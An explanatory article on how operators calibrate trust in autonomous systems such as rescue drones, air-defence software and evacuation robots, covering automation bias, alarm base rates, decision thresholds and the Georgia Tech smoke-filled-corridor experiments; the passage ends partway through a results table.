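# Trust in Autonomous Systems in Disaster Zones and Combat: Calibrating Human Reliance

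## What is trust in an autonomous system, and why do disasters and combat make it hard?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses an action, and takes or recommends it, operating for some time without step-by-step human direction. Rescue services send such machines over floodwater and into rubble. Armed forces use them to intercept missiles, guide munitions and pick out targets. A human operator usually supervises the machine or decides whether to act on its output. Research on trust in these systems covers how operators make that decision and how to keep their reliance in line with what the machine can do.

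In a disaster or in combat, an operator may have to act before there is time to check a machine's answer properly. Suppose a search team flies a drone with a thermal camera over a block of flats that collapsed in an earthquake, and the software marks the building as empty. The team leader can move on to the next building, where someone may be alive, or spend an hour searching this one by hand. Or suppose an air-defence crew is watching a track, the radar system's running record of one object in the sky, and the software labels it hostile. The crew can fire, or wait for better evidence while the object comes closer. Firing may kill a friendly or civilian aircrew if the label is wrong, and waiting may kill the people the crew is protecting if it is right.

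### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable. Reliance is what the operator then does, whether that is following the machine's advice, letting it act, or overriding it. Lee and See separated the two with a four-step chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude helps form an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect the intention, and an operator who intends to use the machine may not have time to switch it on.

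Some earlier authors defined trust as a willingness to rely, or even as the act of relying. If trust is the act of relying, anyone who relies on a machine trusts it by definition, so trust cannot help explain why they rely on it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely how well it actually performs the task under the conditions at hand. This may differ from how well it appears to perform, a distinction that Taylor (2022) drew in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* for software that flies a fighter aircraft in a dogfight. Calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness. Over-trust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less.

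Trust that matches a machine's performance on average can still be wrong in a particular situation. Lee and See added two properties to account for this. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes better performance from worse, and specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine or its condition at a particular moment. Suppose a drone finds people reliably in open fields but poorly under concrete. If a team leader trusts it moderately in both places, that trust may look right on average, but it is too low in the field and too high at the collapsed building.

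Parasuraman and Riley gave the failures their usual names in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See's example is the crew of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is the share of cases examined that contain what the system is looking for, and operators learn to ignore the false alarms that result. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effect on the people left supervising it.

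### When trust and reliance come apart

An overloaded operator may rely on a machine that he distrusts. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) had 40 US Air Force officers and cadets simulate the job of a weapons director, who steers fighters from aboard a radar aircraft. Software recommended moves, and participants could accept one with a click or accept all the current ones together. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some work with the mouse. Daly told half the participants that an enemy attack on the information system had put the software's recommendations in doubt, and gave half of each group about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle as the other half.

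Hearing the story of the attack lowered people's trust in the software. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust among those who heard it was 3.5 at low workload and 3.4 at high workload, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 among those who did not. Yet those who heard it accepted 42% of the software's recommendations at low workload and 62% at high workload. Their trust had not risen, but they had less time to work without the software.

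The exact percentages deserve little weight because each group had only ten people, none of them a trained weapons director. The US Army has since found a similar pattern among working aviators. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 aviators manage four simulated cockpit tasks, each of which they could hand over to automation. Neither their general readiness to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when they rated their workload as higher, and they used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. A sample of 17 can easily miss a modest effect of trust, and trust and use were fairly closely correlated (0.68) across Daly's 40 participants. Trust seems to be one of several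 causes of reliance, and workload can outweigh it.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that people trust the machine too much, which may be false and may lead to the wrong remedy. Telling Daly's busy participants about the machine's faults would have done little, because they already doubted it. Giving each of them fewer aircraft to handle might have helped.

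### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice drawn from more than one kind of data, names each of the four combinations. The table applies these names to the drone that marks a building as empty.

| | Team follows the advice and moves on | Team rejects the advice and searches |
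|---|---|---|
| **Building is empty (advice right)** | Correct adherence: the team saves an hour | Detrimental override: the team loses an hour that someone elsewhere needed |
| **Someone is inside (advice wrong)** | Detrimental adherence: the team leaves a survivor behind | Corrective override: the team finds the survivor |

In that experiment, the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they followed right advice on 54.2% and wrong advice on 15.3%. Their choice to follow or reject the advice was therefore correct about 64% of the time, while accepting all of it would have been correct 75% of the time. The right amount of reliance also depends on how much harm each kind of error causes and how well the operator would do alone, so this result does not show that operators should accept all advice.

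How often people follow a machine is a poor measure of whether they can tell its good advice from its bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for being able to tell the difference and acting on it. Users of a very accurate system may score well by accepting all its advice, but they will have no protection when it fails. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a milder case, in which participants using one version of an interface followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice, while those using another version followed more of the right advice (77.4%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

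Researchers also classify the errors that come from following a machine by what the machine did. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong cue, as when Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified as missiles. In an error of omission, the machine gives no warning and the operator, who is counting on one, does nothing. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening. Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cues, or the absence of them, instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

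Search teams and air-defence crews can both make either kind of error, but the worst case differs. For a search team, it is missing a survivor, which is an error of omission. For an air-defence crew, a false "hostile" identification and a missed missile can both kill, and a threshold that protects against one makes the other more likely.

### The machines, and the person's place in the loop

Autonomous systems used in disasters include guide robots that lead people out of burning buildings, ground robots that crawl through rubble, and drones that search from the air. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) divides military systems into three categories. The first is software that analyses data, for instance by sorting drone footage. The second is machines that act in the physical world, such as missile defences, loitering munitions that circle over an area before they strike, and uncrewed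 aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted ones. The third is decision-support systems, which recommend an action, such as striking a particular target, and leave the approval to a person.

Mayer argued that the stakes of misplaced trust are lowest in data analysis, higher in autonomous machines, and highest in decision support, partly because each layer depends on the one before it. A commander who approves a recommended target is also trusting the software that interpreted the images, often without seeing that software operate.

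A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens, so the machine waits if that person is distracted. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the machine goes ahead unless they do, so if they are distracted it fires, or crosses a building off the search list, without a human check. Some armed forces want the second arrangement for missile defence because approval may come too late, and Lee and See cite a proposal to give automation the final authority in some time-critical situations. Both labels describe only formal authority. Someone with four seconds to approve a launch is in the loop, but may have no more real influence on the outcome than someone watching from outside it.

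Autonomous systems are built to spare people danger as well as effort. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a supply convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. A unit that distrusts a reliable system loses such benefits.

### What sets disasters and combat apart

Much of the early evidence on trust in automation came from real and simulated industrial plants. In one series of experiments that Lee and See review, operators ran a simulated plant and could hand its pumps over to automatic controllers. They used the controllers repeatedly and could watch them succeed or fail. Their trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, and an equation in which trust follows performance with a lag accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in how much they relied on the automation. People can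 learn roughly how far to trust a machine when they use it repeatedly and see the results, but disasters and combat take away most of those conditions.

The largest loss is feedback on whether the machine was right. A search team that accepts a drone's report that no one is under a slab, and moves on, may never learn that someone was there, or may learn it weeks later when diggers clear the site. A team that rejects the report and searches finds out the same day. Teams therefore discover missed survivors mainly when they distrust the drone, and their trust can keep rising despite errors that nobody has noticed. Lee and See describe the same loop in general terms, saying that operators monitor a trusted machine less, so occasional faults may not reduce their trust. Distrust also sustains itself, because people who stop using a machine no longer see what it does well.

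Crews may also use the machine for the first time during the operation itself. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Early on, operators have seen little of the machine's performance, so they rely on its stated purpose. They may trust a borrowed drone more because it is described as a "survivor detector".

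Even a long record of good performance may not carry over to a disaster or a war. Konaev and colleagues warned that machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from data, do well in stable test environments and worse in new situations. They cited the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognised pedestrians accurately in simulations but was poor at handling people who crossed outside a crosswalk or walked beside a bicycle. Earthquakes and wars produce many situations that no test included. Dust on a lens or a knocked antenna can also make a machine perform worse from one hour to the next without any sign on the display, and trust based on last week's performance will then be too high. If the radio link drops as well, the operator can neither query the machine nor call it back, and has to decide from the last picture received.

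Besides having little time to check an automated system, search leaders and air-defence crews nearly always have other duties. In the experiments that Lee and See summarise, people whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, while people with other duties missed many, and experienced pilots did no better. Search leaders and air-defence crews also often cannot undo their mistakes, whereas a plant operator can usually throw away a spoiled batch and adjust the pump.

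In combat, unlike in disasters, an enemy tries to make the machine fail. Konaev and colleagues describe attackers who corrupt a system's training data or alter images in ways people cannot see. In one demonstration, an algorithm mistook a picture of a turtle for a gun. Peacetime trials therefore do little to predict a machine's error rate against someone looking for its weak points. The enemy can also try to undermine the operator's trust. In Daly's experiment, nobody had tampered with the software, but among participants with a light workload, a report of an attack was associated with a fall in acceptance of its recommendations from 82% to 42%. Daly concluded that in military use, a suspected attack could slow an adversary's decisions, whether or not the attack was real.

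Lee and See's definition of trust assumes that the person who trusts is also the person who is vulnerable. That holds for someone who follows a guide robot through smoke, but it often fails elsewhere. When a search team accepts a wrong report that a building is empty, or an analyst approves a wrong target, the harm falls on the people inside, who had no say in how far to trust the machine. Believing the machine can also be safer for the operator whether or not the machine is right. An air-defence crew may die if it doubts a true warning, but if it believes a false one, the harm falls on the aircraft. Rescuers who doubt a true report that a building is empty risk their lives in an unstable structure, but if they believe a false one, they stay safe outside.

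## How much should an operator rely on the machine?

An operator who receives a warning can make two mistakes: acting on it when it is false, and ignoring it when it is true. According to decision theory, whether to act should depend on the probability that the warning is true and the relative harm of the two mistakes. A search team and an air-defence crew may therefore have to respond in opposite ways to warnings that are equally likely to be true.

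### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a warning is true, C_false the cost of acting on a false warning, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a true one. If the operator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the operator does nothing, it is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

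The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody has to put a value on a life. But somebody has to decide how many wasted searches are worth making to avoid missing one survivor, because the formula can't determine that.

Each C value measures how much worse the mistake is than the right choice in the same situation. If an interceptor would probably fail to hit a real missile, holding fire loses less, so C_miss is smaller and the threshold is higher.

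Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use an equivalent rule from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a real event from background noise. An observer should report an event when the evidence is more than β times as likely with the event as without it, where

β = (1 − base rate) / base rate × C_false / C_miss

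In their first experiment, students inspected simulated factory items, 40% of them defective. Rejecting a good item left a student 2 points worse off than accepting it, and accepting a defective item left the student 3 points worse off than rejecting it. β was therefore (0.6 / 0.4) × (2 / 3) = 1, so a student should reject anything that looked even slightly more like a defective item than a good one. The cost threshold gives the same rule. It is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%, which equals the share of defective items, so any evidence of a defect raises the probability of one above the threshold.

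A detector's 95% accuracy is not enough reason to follow it nearly always. Overall accuracy is not the probability that a particular alarm is true, and even that probability doesn't settle whether to act on the alarm. The decision also depends on how the harm of acting on a false alarm compares with the harm of ignoring a true one.

### A detector that is 95% accurate

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 scenes, 10 of which contain what the operator is looking for. It detects 90% of those and gives false alarms on 5% of the rest. The table shows the average results to expect.

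| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Target absent** | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| **Total** | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |
| **Chance that a target is present** | 15% | 0.1% | 1% |

The detector is right about 95% of scenes, but only 15% of its alarms are true. Empty scenes are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. A detector that never gave an alarm would be right about 99% of scenes but would miss every target. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds.

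Suppose a search team is looking for survivors, and missing one is 100 times as bad as a wasted search. The threshold for searching is then a 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%, chance of finding someone. An alarm with a 15% chance of being true is well above that, so the team should search on every alarm, even though about 85% of those searches will find nobody.

Suppose instead that an air-defence crew is looking for enemy aircraft, and shooting down a friendly one is 20 times as bad as letting an enemy pass. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%. Even if half of the aircraft were hostile, an alarm from this detector would be correct only 94.7% of the time, just below the threshold, so the crew should not fire on the alarm alone.

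Real base rates can be much lower than 1%. The Brookings article *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a US Defense Science Board count from the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. There were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic-missile attacks that Patriot air-defence batteries might have had to counter. If a detector with the error rates in the example, which are not the Patriot's own, had examined each of these once, it would have given about 8 true alarms and 2,050 false ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms would have been true. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a detector that caught all nine missiles could give no more than one false alarm in about 90,000 sorties if 95% of its alarms were to be true.

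The relative harm of ignoring a true alarm and acting on a false one also changes with the situation. If an incoming missile may be about to kill the crew itself, and they judge that as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold falls to 50%. An alarm that is true 0.4% of the time is still far below that. When search teams have more alarms than people to answer them, a wasted search also delays the search of another building where someone may be alive. The team should then rank the alarms by how likely each is to be true and how long a survivor there could last, instead of treating every alarm above 1% alike.

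### Following alarms and relying on silence

An operator has to decide what to do when the machine gives an alarm and what to do when it gives none, which is why the example has two probabilities. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting when there is no alarm "reliance". Many other researchers use "reliance" for both, so "following alarms" and "relying on silence" are clearer. An operator's readiness to follow alarms should depend on how often alarms are correct, and readiness to rely on silence should depend on how often silence is correct. In the example, alarms are correct 15% of the time and silence 99.9% of the time, so the detector is poor at showing where targets are but very good at ruling them out.

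The search team can rely on the machine when it raises no alarm, because the 0.1% chance of missing a survivor is below the 1% threshold. With these error rates, the best policy is to search only where the machine raises an alarm, as long as missing a survivor is between 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a wasted search. If it is more than 940 times as bad, the team should search everywhere.

A higher base rate of survivors can also make the detector's silence insufficient reason to skip a search. Suppose the team moves from scattered farmhouses to a collapsed block of flats, where one scene in ten holds a survivor. The detector still catches 90% of survivors and still gives false alarms on 5% of empty scenes, but when it is silent, there is now a 1.2% chance that someone is there. That is above the threshold, so the team should search anyway.

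Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, applied Meyer's distinction to people flying a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. They linked false alarms to operators' willingness to follow alarms, and misses to their willingness to rely on the system when it was silent. Later work found that people do not separate these two responses so clearly.

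In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits, each for two seconds, and asked whether the grid contained a 3. Half did. In some blocks of trials, a red cue (the digit is there) or a green cue (it is not) came before each grid. For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, and green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. For the other two groups, the researchers swapped the red and green figures.

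Students rightly followed red cues about as much when the green cues were poor as when they were good. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students gave no detectable weight to the green cues, 90% of which were right. Students saw a cue on every trial and learned each time whether they had answered correctly, so the idea that people notice false alarms more easily than misses does not explain this result well. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that people may still pay more attention to alarms, or that they fear misses so much that any fault in the machine makes them unwilling to hold back when the cue is green.

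Douer and Meyer found a stronger version of this in a second experiment, which compared two machines that were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones. One used a balanced cut-off. The other gave an alarm on even slight evidence of a defect, so it flagged 80% of items. Its alarms were right 51% of the time and its silences 99% of the time. Students responded to the alarms about as they should have, but gave the silences far too little weight. They also rated this machine's ability to tell the items apart at 3.6 out of 7, against 5.9 for the other machine.

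A survivor detector will probably resemble the machine that flags nearly everything, because whoever sets its cut-off will want to miss nobody. False alarms may then make crews distrust it and waste time searching places it has correctly ruled out. But *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes reports that clinicians defer to a machine most when it indicates that a case is normal. Feedback may explain the difference. The students found out at once whenever the machine missed something, whereas a clinician who sends a patient home may not hear about a missed tumour for months, if at all. Search teams get feedback more like the clinician's than the students'.

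### When a second look adds information

An operator who is unsure about an alarm may be able to gather more evidence. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the example, the odds that a scene holds a target start at 1 to 99. An alarm is 18 times as likely at a scene with a target (90%) as at one without (5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18, making them 1 to 5.5, which is the 15% probability in the table.

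If a second detector is equally good and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, its alarm multiplies the odds by 18 again. The probability rises to 77%, still too low for the air-defence crew. A third independent alarm would raise it to 98%, above the crew's threshold.

A human check adds little when the analyst reviews the same image that set off the alarm, though people often treat it as one of these independent detectors. Suppose the analyst would confirm 90% of the real targets but also 60% of the false alarms, because the patch of warm debris that fooled the software looks like a person to the analyst too. The analyst's agreement then multiplies the odds of a real target by only 90 / 60, or 1.5, and the probability rises from 15% to 21%. If the analyst confirmed everything, it would not rise at all. A check adds much more when it draws on different evidence, such as a listening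 device or a dog at the rubble, or a radio call and a flight plan for the aircraft.

A check is also useless if no result could change the decision. When the search team gets an alarm, silence from an independent second detector lowers the probability of a survivor only to 1.9%, still above the 1% threshold for searching, so the team should have skipped the second look and started digging. A second look at the silent scenes could change the decision, since an alarm there would raise the probability from 0.1% to 1.9%. Checking all 941.5 silent scenes would give a 90% chance of finding the one missed survivor, but would also cause about 47 more wasted searches. If each wasted search takes an hour, and the team counts a missed survivor as 100 times as bad as a wasted search, these second looks are worthwhile only if each takes less than about three minutes.

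Douer and Meyer's first experiment measured how well people combine their own evidence with a machine's. Students judged whether items were defective by the length of a rectangle on the screen, and a machine that assessed the items independently showed a red or green light. The researchers varied the sensitivity of both student and machine, meaning how well each could tell defective items from good ones. With a balanced cut-off, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 catches 69% of defective items and wrongly flags 31% of good ones. With a sensitivity of 2.3, the figures are 87% and 13%.

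| Student's own sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Best possible together | Achieved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The clearest gain came when student and machine were both good. Students who judged poorly but had a strong machine could at best match the machine alone, and they did worse than that because they kept overruling it. Wiczorek and colleagues found the same in all four of their groups, where students would have done better by simply obeying the cues.

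Douer and Meyer also calculated how much the human contributed to each decision. Their measure, H(X|Y) / H(X), is the share of uncertainty about the human's action that remains when the machine's output is known. It is 0% for an operator who always does what the machine indicates and 100% for one whose choices are unrelated to its output. For weak judges with a strong machine, the best value was 12%, but the students' was 46%. Douer and Meyer concluded that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee a meaningful human contribution. However, their students were making a single narrow judgement about a rectangle. An air-defence operator may have information that the radar cannot provide, such as that a friendly squadron is due back in ten minutes.

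Seeing the machine's answer first can sway even an operator who has good evidence of their own. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated, and a system that failed this often might not stay in use for long. Still, the experienced radiologists had the skill to rate most mammograms correctly, and the wrong suggestions stopped many of them from using it. Operators who have time can protect their own judgement by recording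 it before they see the machine's.

### Why the numbers are uncertain in the field

All these calculations assume that someone knows the base rate and the machine's error rates. Before an operation, the base rate is a guess about how many people were at home or how many missiles the enemy will fire. According to Brookings, the US Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. If those attacks had come, a much larger share of the alarms would have been true, and settings that gave the machine more freedom would have made more sense.

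The error rates come from tests, and the machine may do worse in the field without any visible sign. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a system facing unfamiliar input may go on making confident predictions, and that a busy clinician used to its being right may not question them. So displaying the machine's confidence helps only if that confidence drops when the input is unfamiliar.

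An enemy can deliberately change the error rates. If decoys raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 20%, the share of alarms that are true would fall from 15% to about 4%. Camouflage would make the machine miss more of what it is looking for, so the absence of an alarm would be less reliable too. Several detectors may fail together if the same disguise fools them all, and the calculation that multiplied the odds by 18 for each alarm will then be badly wrong.

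A software update may fix one fault and introduce another, so the old version's record is only partial evidence of how the new one will perform. An operator who sees the same screen and name may not know that anything has changed.

Operators would have trouble keeping up even if they could see all these changes. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews how trust changes over time. People's trust at one moment closely predicts their trust at the next. It reacts more to failures than to successes, and when a system's reliability is constant, trust changes less as people gain experience. Trust may therefore lag well behind a sudden change in the machine. Most of the studies reviewed used systems with constant reliability, so there is less evidence about how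 large the lag would be in a disaster or a battle.

### The rule of three

A long record without failures seems to be the best ground for trusting a machine, and statistics can show how much it proves. Suppose a machine fails with probability f on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

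(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials with no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A drone that has flown 300 sorties without a failure may still have a failure rate as high as 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, 300 sorties in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

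Very low failure rates therefore take a very long time to demonstrate. Showing that the detector gives no more than one false alarm in 90,000 sorties would take about 270,000 sorties without a false alarm, more than six times as many as were flown in that first month over Iraq.

Only trials with something to find count towards the miss rate. If 300 scenes included three survivors and the drone found all three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63%. (The approximation fails with so few trials, so this figure comes from solving (1 − f)³ = 0.05 directly.) Teams can hide volunteers or heated dummies so that every trial tests for a miss, but a dummy under a tarpaulin is much easier to find than a person under a concrete slab.

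The rule also assumes that trials are independent, that conditions stay the same and that somebody notices every failure. Three hundred flights over the same field in good weather count as far fewer than 300 independent trials of the drone in an earthquake zone. If no one checks the places the drone marked as empty, it may have a clean record only because its mistakes were never found.

### Why people check a reliable machine less well

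A machine that rarely fails gives its operator little reason to keep checking it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested how this affects people's ability to catch failures. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. When the automation missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

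For some participants, the automation caught the same share of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two rates. Participants with the alternating rate were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while those with a constant rate caught far fewer. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but the constant-rate participants still did not fully catch up.

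Whether the constant rate was high or low made no significant difference. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that the machine's consistency made people check it less carefully. The researchers explained this with the psychological idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

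*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found the same effect among 40 people over four half-hour sessions. People using automation whose reliability stayed constant became substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes. The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working without them.

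But giving the operator just one task does not always solve the problem. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, where checking whether the machine is right takes much more effort than seeing that the needle on a gauge is off centre. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a rifle or a shovel is more like diagnosis. The evidence is uneven, because the studies reported the bias in different ways and few tested it statistically against a group without automation.

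Neither Parasuraman experiment tested a machine that works at least 99% of the time. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could be a problem there too, which seems likely, because such a machine can go for long periods without a visible failure and so seem perfectly consistent. Checking it less is partly sensible, since each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose an upgrade cuts a machine's errors from 20 to 2 in every 1,000 recommendations, and its operators, who now see few errors, catch only 30% of them, down from 80%. The number of errors that get through falls from 4 to 1.4, so the upgrade still improves safety. But a designer who assumed that operators would keep catching 80% would have predicted 0.4, and may have approved the machine for a job that required an error rate that low.

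Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. Parasuraman and colleagues' single-task participants did well for that long, but their gauges produced a fault more than once a minute. An alarm can monitor for faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

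Her more serious objection concerns machines that do the job better than people. A computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which results to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Douer and Meyer's weak judges were in much the same position, and they made the results worse when they tried to correct the strong machine. Bainbridge's argument is weaker where the operator knows something the computer does not, such as the flight plan of a returning squadron.

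Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may handle the controls like a beginner when taking over. The operator also needs to understand what is going on, and plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out. Yet a machine usually needs human help when something unusual has happened, and the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most operator training.

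She also thought that some failures happen too fast for any operator to handle. A process that can go wrong within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

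## How have people relied on robots in disasters?

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire evacuation to see whether people would follow a robot out of a building. Every participant in the main experiment followed it, including those who had just watched it lose its way. Most of the evidence on trust in rescue robots comes from staged evacuations like this one. There is much less evidence about how firefighters and search teams decide whether to believe a robot in a real disaster.

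### The smoke-filled corridor

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study whose volunteers, most of them college students, thought it was about following a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It went straight to the conference room for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Each volunteer then sat behind a closed door to fill in a survey and read a magazine article.

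Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 went where the robot pointed instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs above it.

Only 13 of them had seen the robot perform badly. All 13 followed it, but with so few people, the true share who would do so could be as low as 79%, at 95% confidence. The experiment also cannot show whether the bad guidance lowered trust, because trust may have fallen somewhat without changing anyone's choice.

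There was also an exit where the robot pointed these 26 people, so following it did not lead them into a trap. To find out whether people follow dangerous advice, the researchers ran smaller versions with 16 more volunteers. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, lists three of these versions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot and a robot that gave incorrect guidance. An experimenter told several of the volunteers that the robot had broken down. In the last version, the robot pointed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two of the six went in and two stayed beside the robot without evacuating, Larson reports in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*.

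Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 volunteers, published in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). The last two rows of the table follow from those totals by subtraction.

| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided them well, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided them badly, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
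| Broke down or could not move | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An error during the emergency therefore had more effect than one made a few minutes earlier, although six people are too few to tell how much more. The two who waited beside the robot neither obeyed nor overrode it. In a real fire, waiting in the smoke for better directions could be as deadly as walking into a dead end.

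### The same team's simulations

The researchers had expected bad guidance to discourage people from using a robot, because it had done so in their online simulations. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited 235 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person had to find the way out of two virtual office-like mazes and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. Of the two poor robots, one took a roundabout 90-second route, and the other drove to a corner with no exit and stopped.

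In one experiment, participants expected a $1 bonus if they got out within 30 seconds, and a smaller one after that, falling to nothing by 90 seconds. In the other, the screen announced an emergency, and participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". The table covers the 90 people in each experiment who had chosen the robot for the first maze, and shows what they did and reported for the second maze.

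| | Chose the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bonus, good robot** | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
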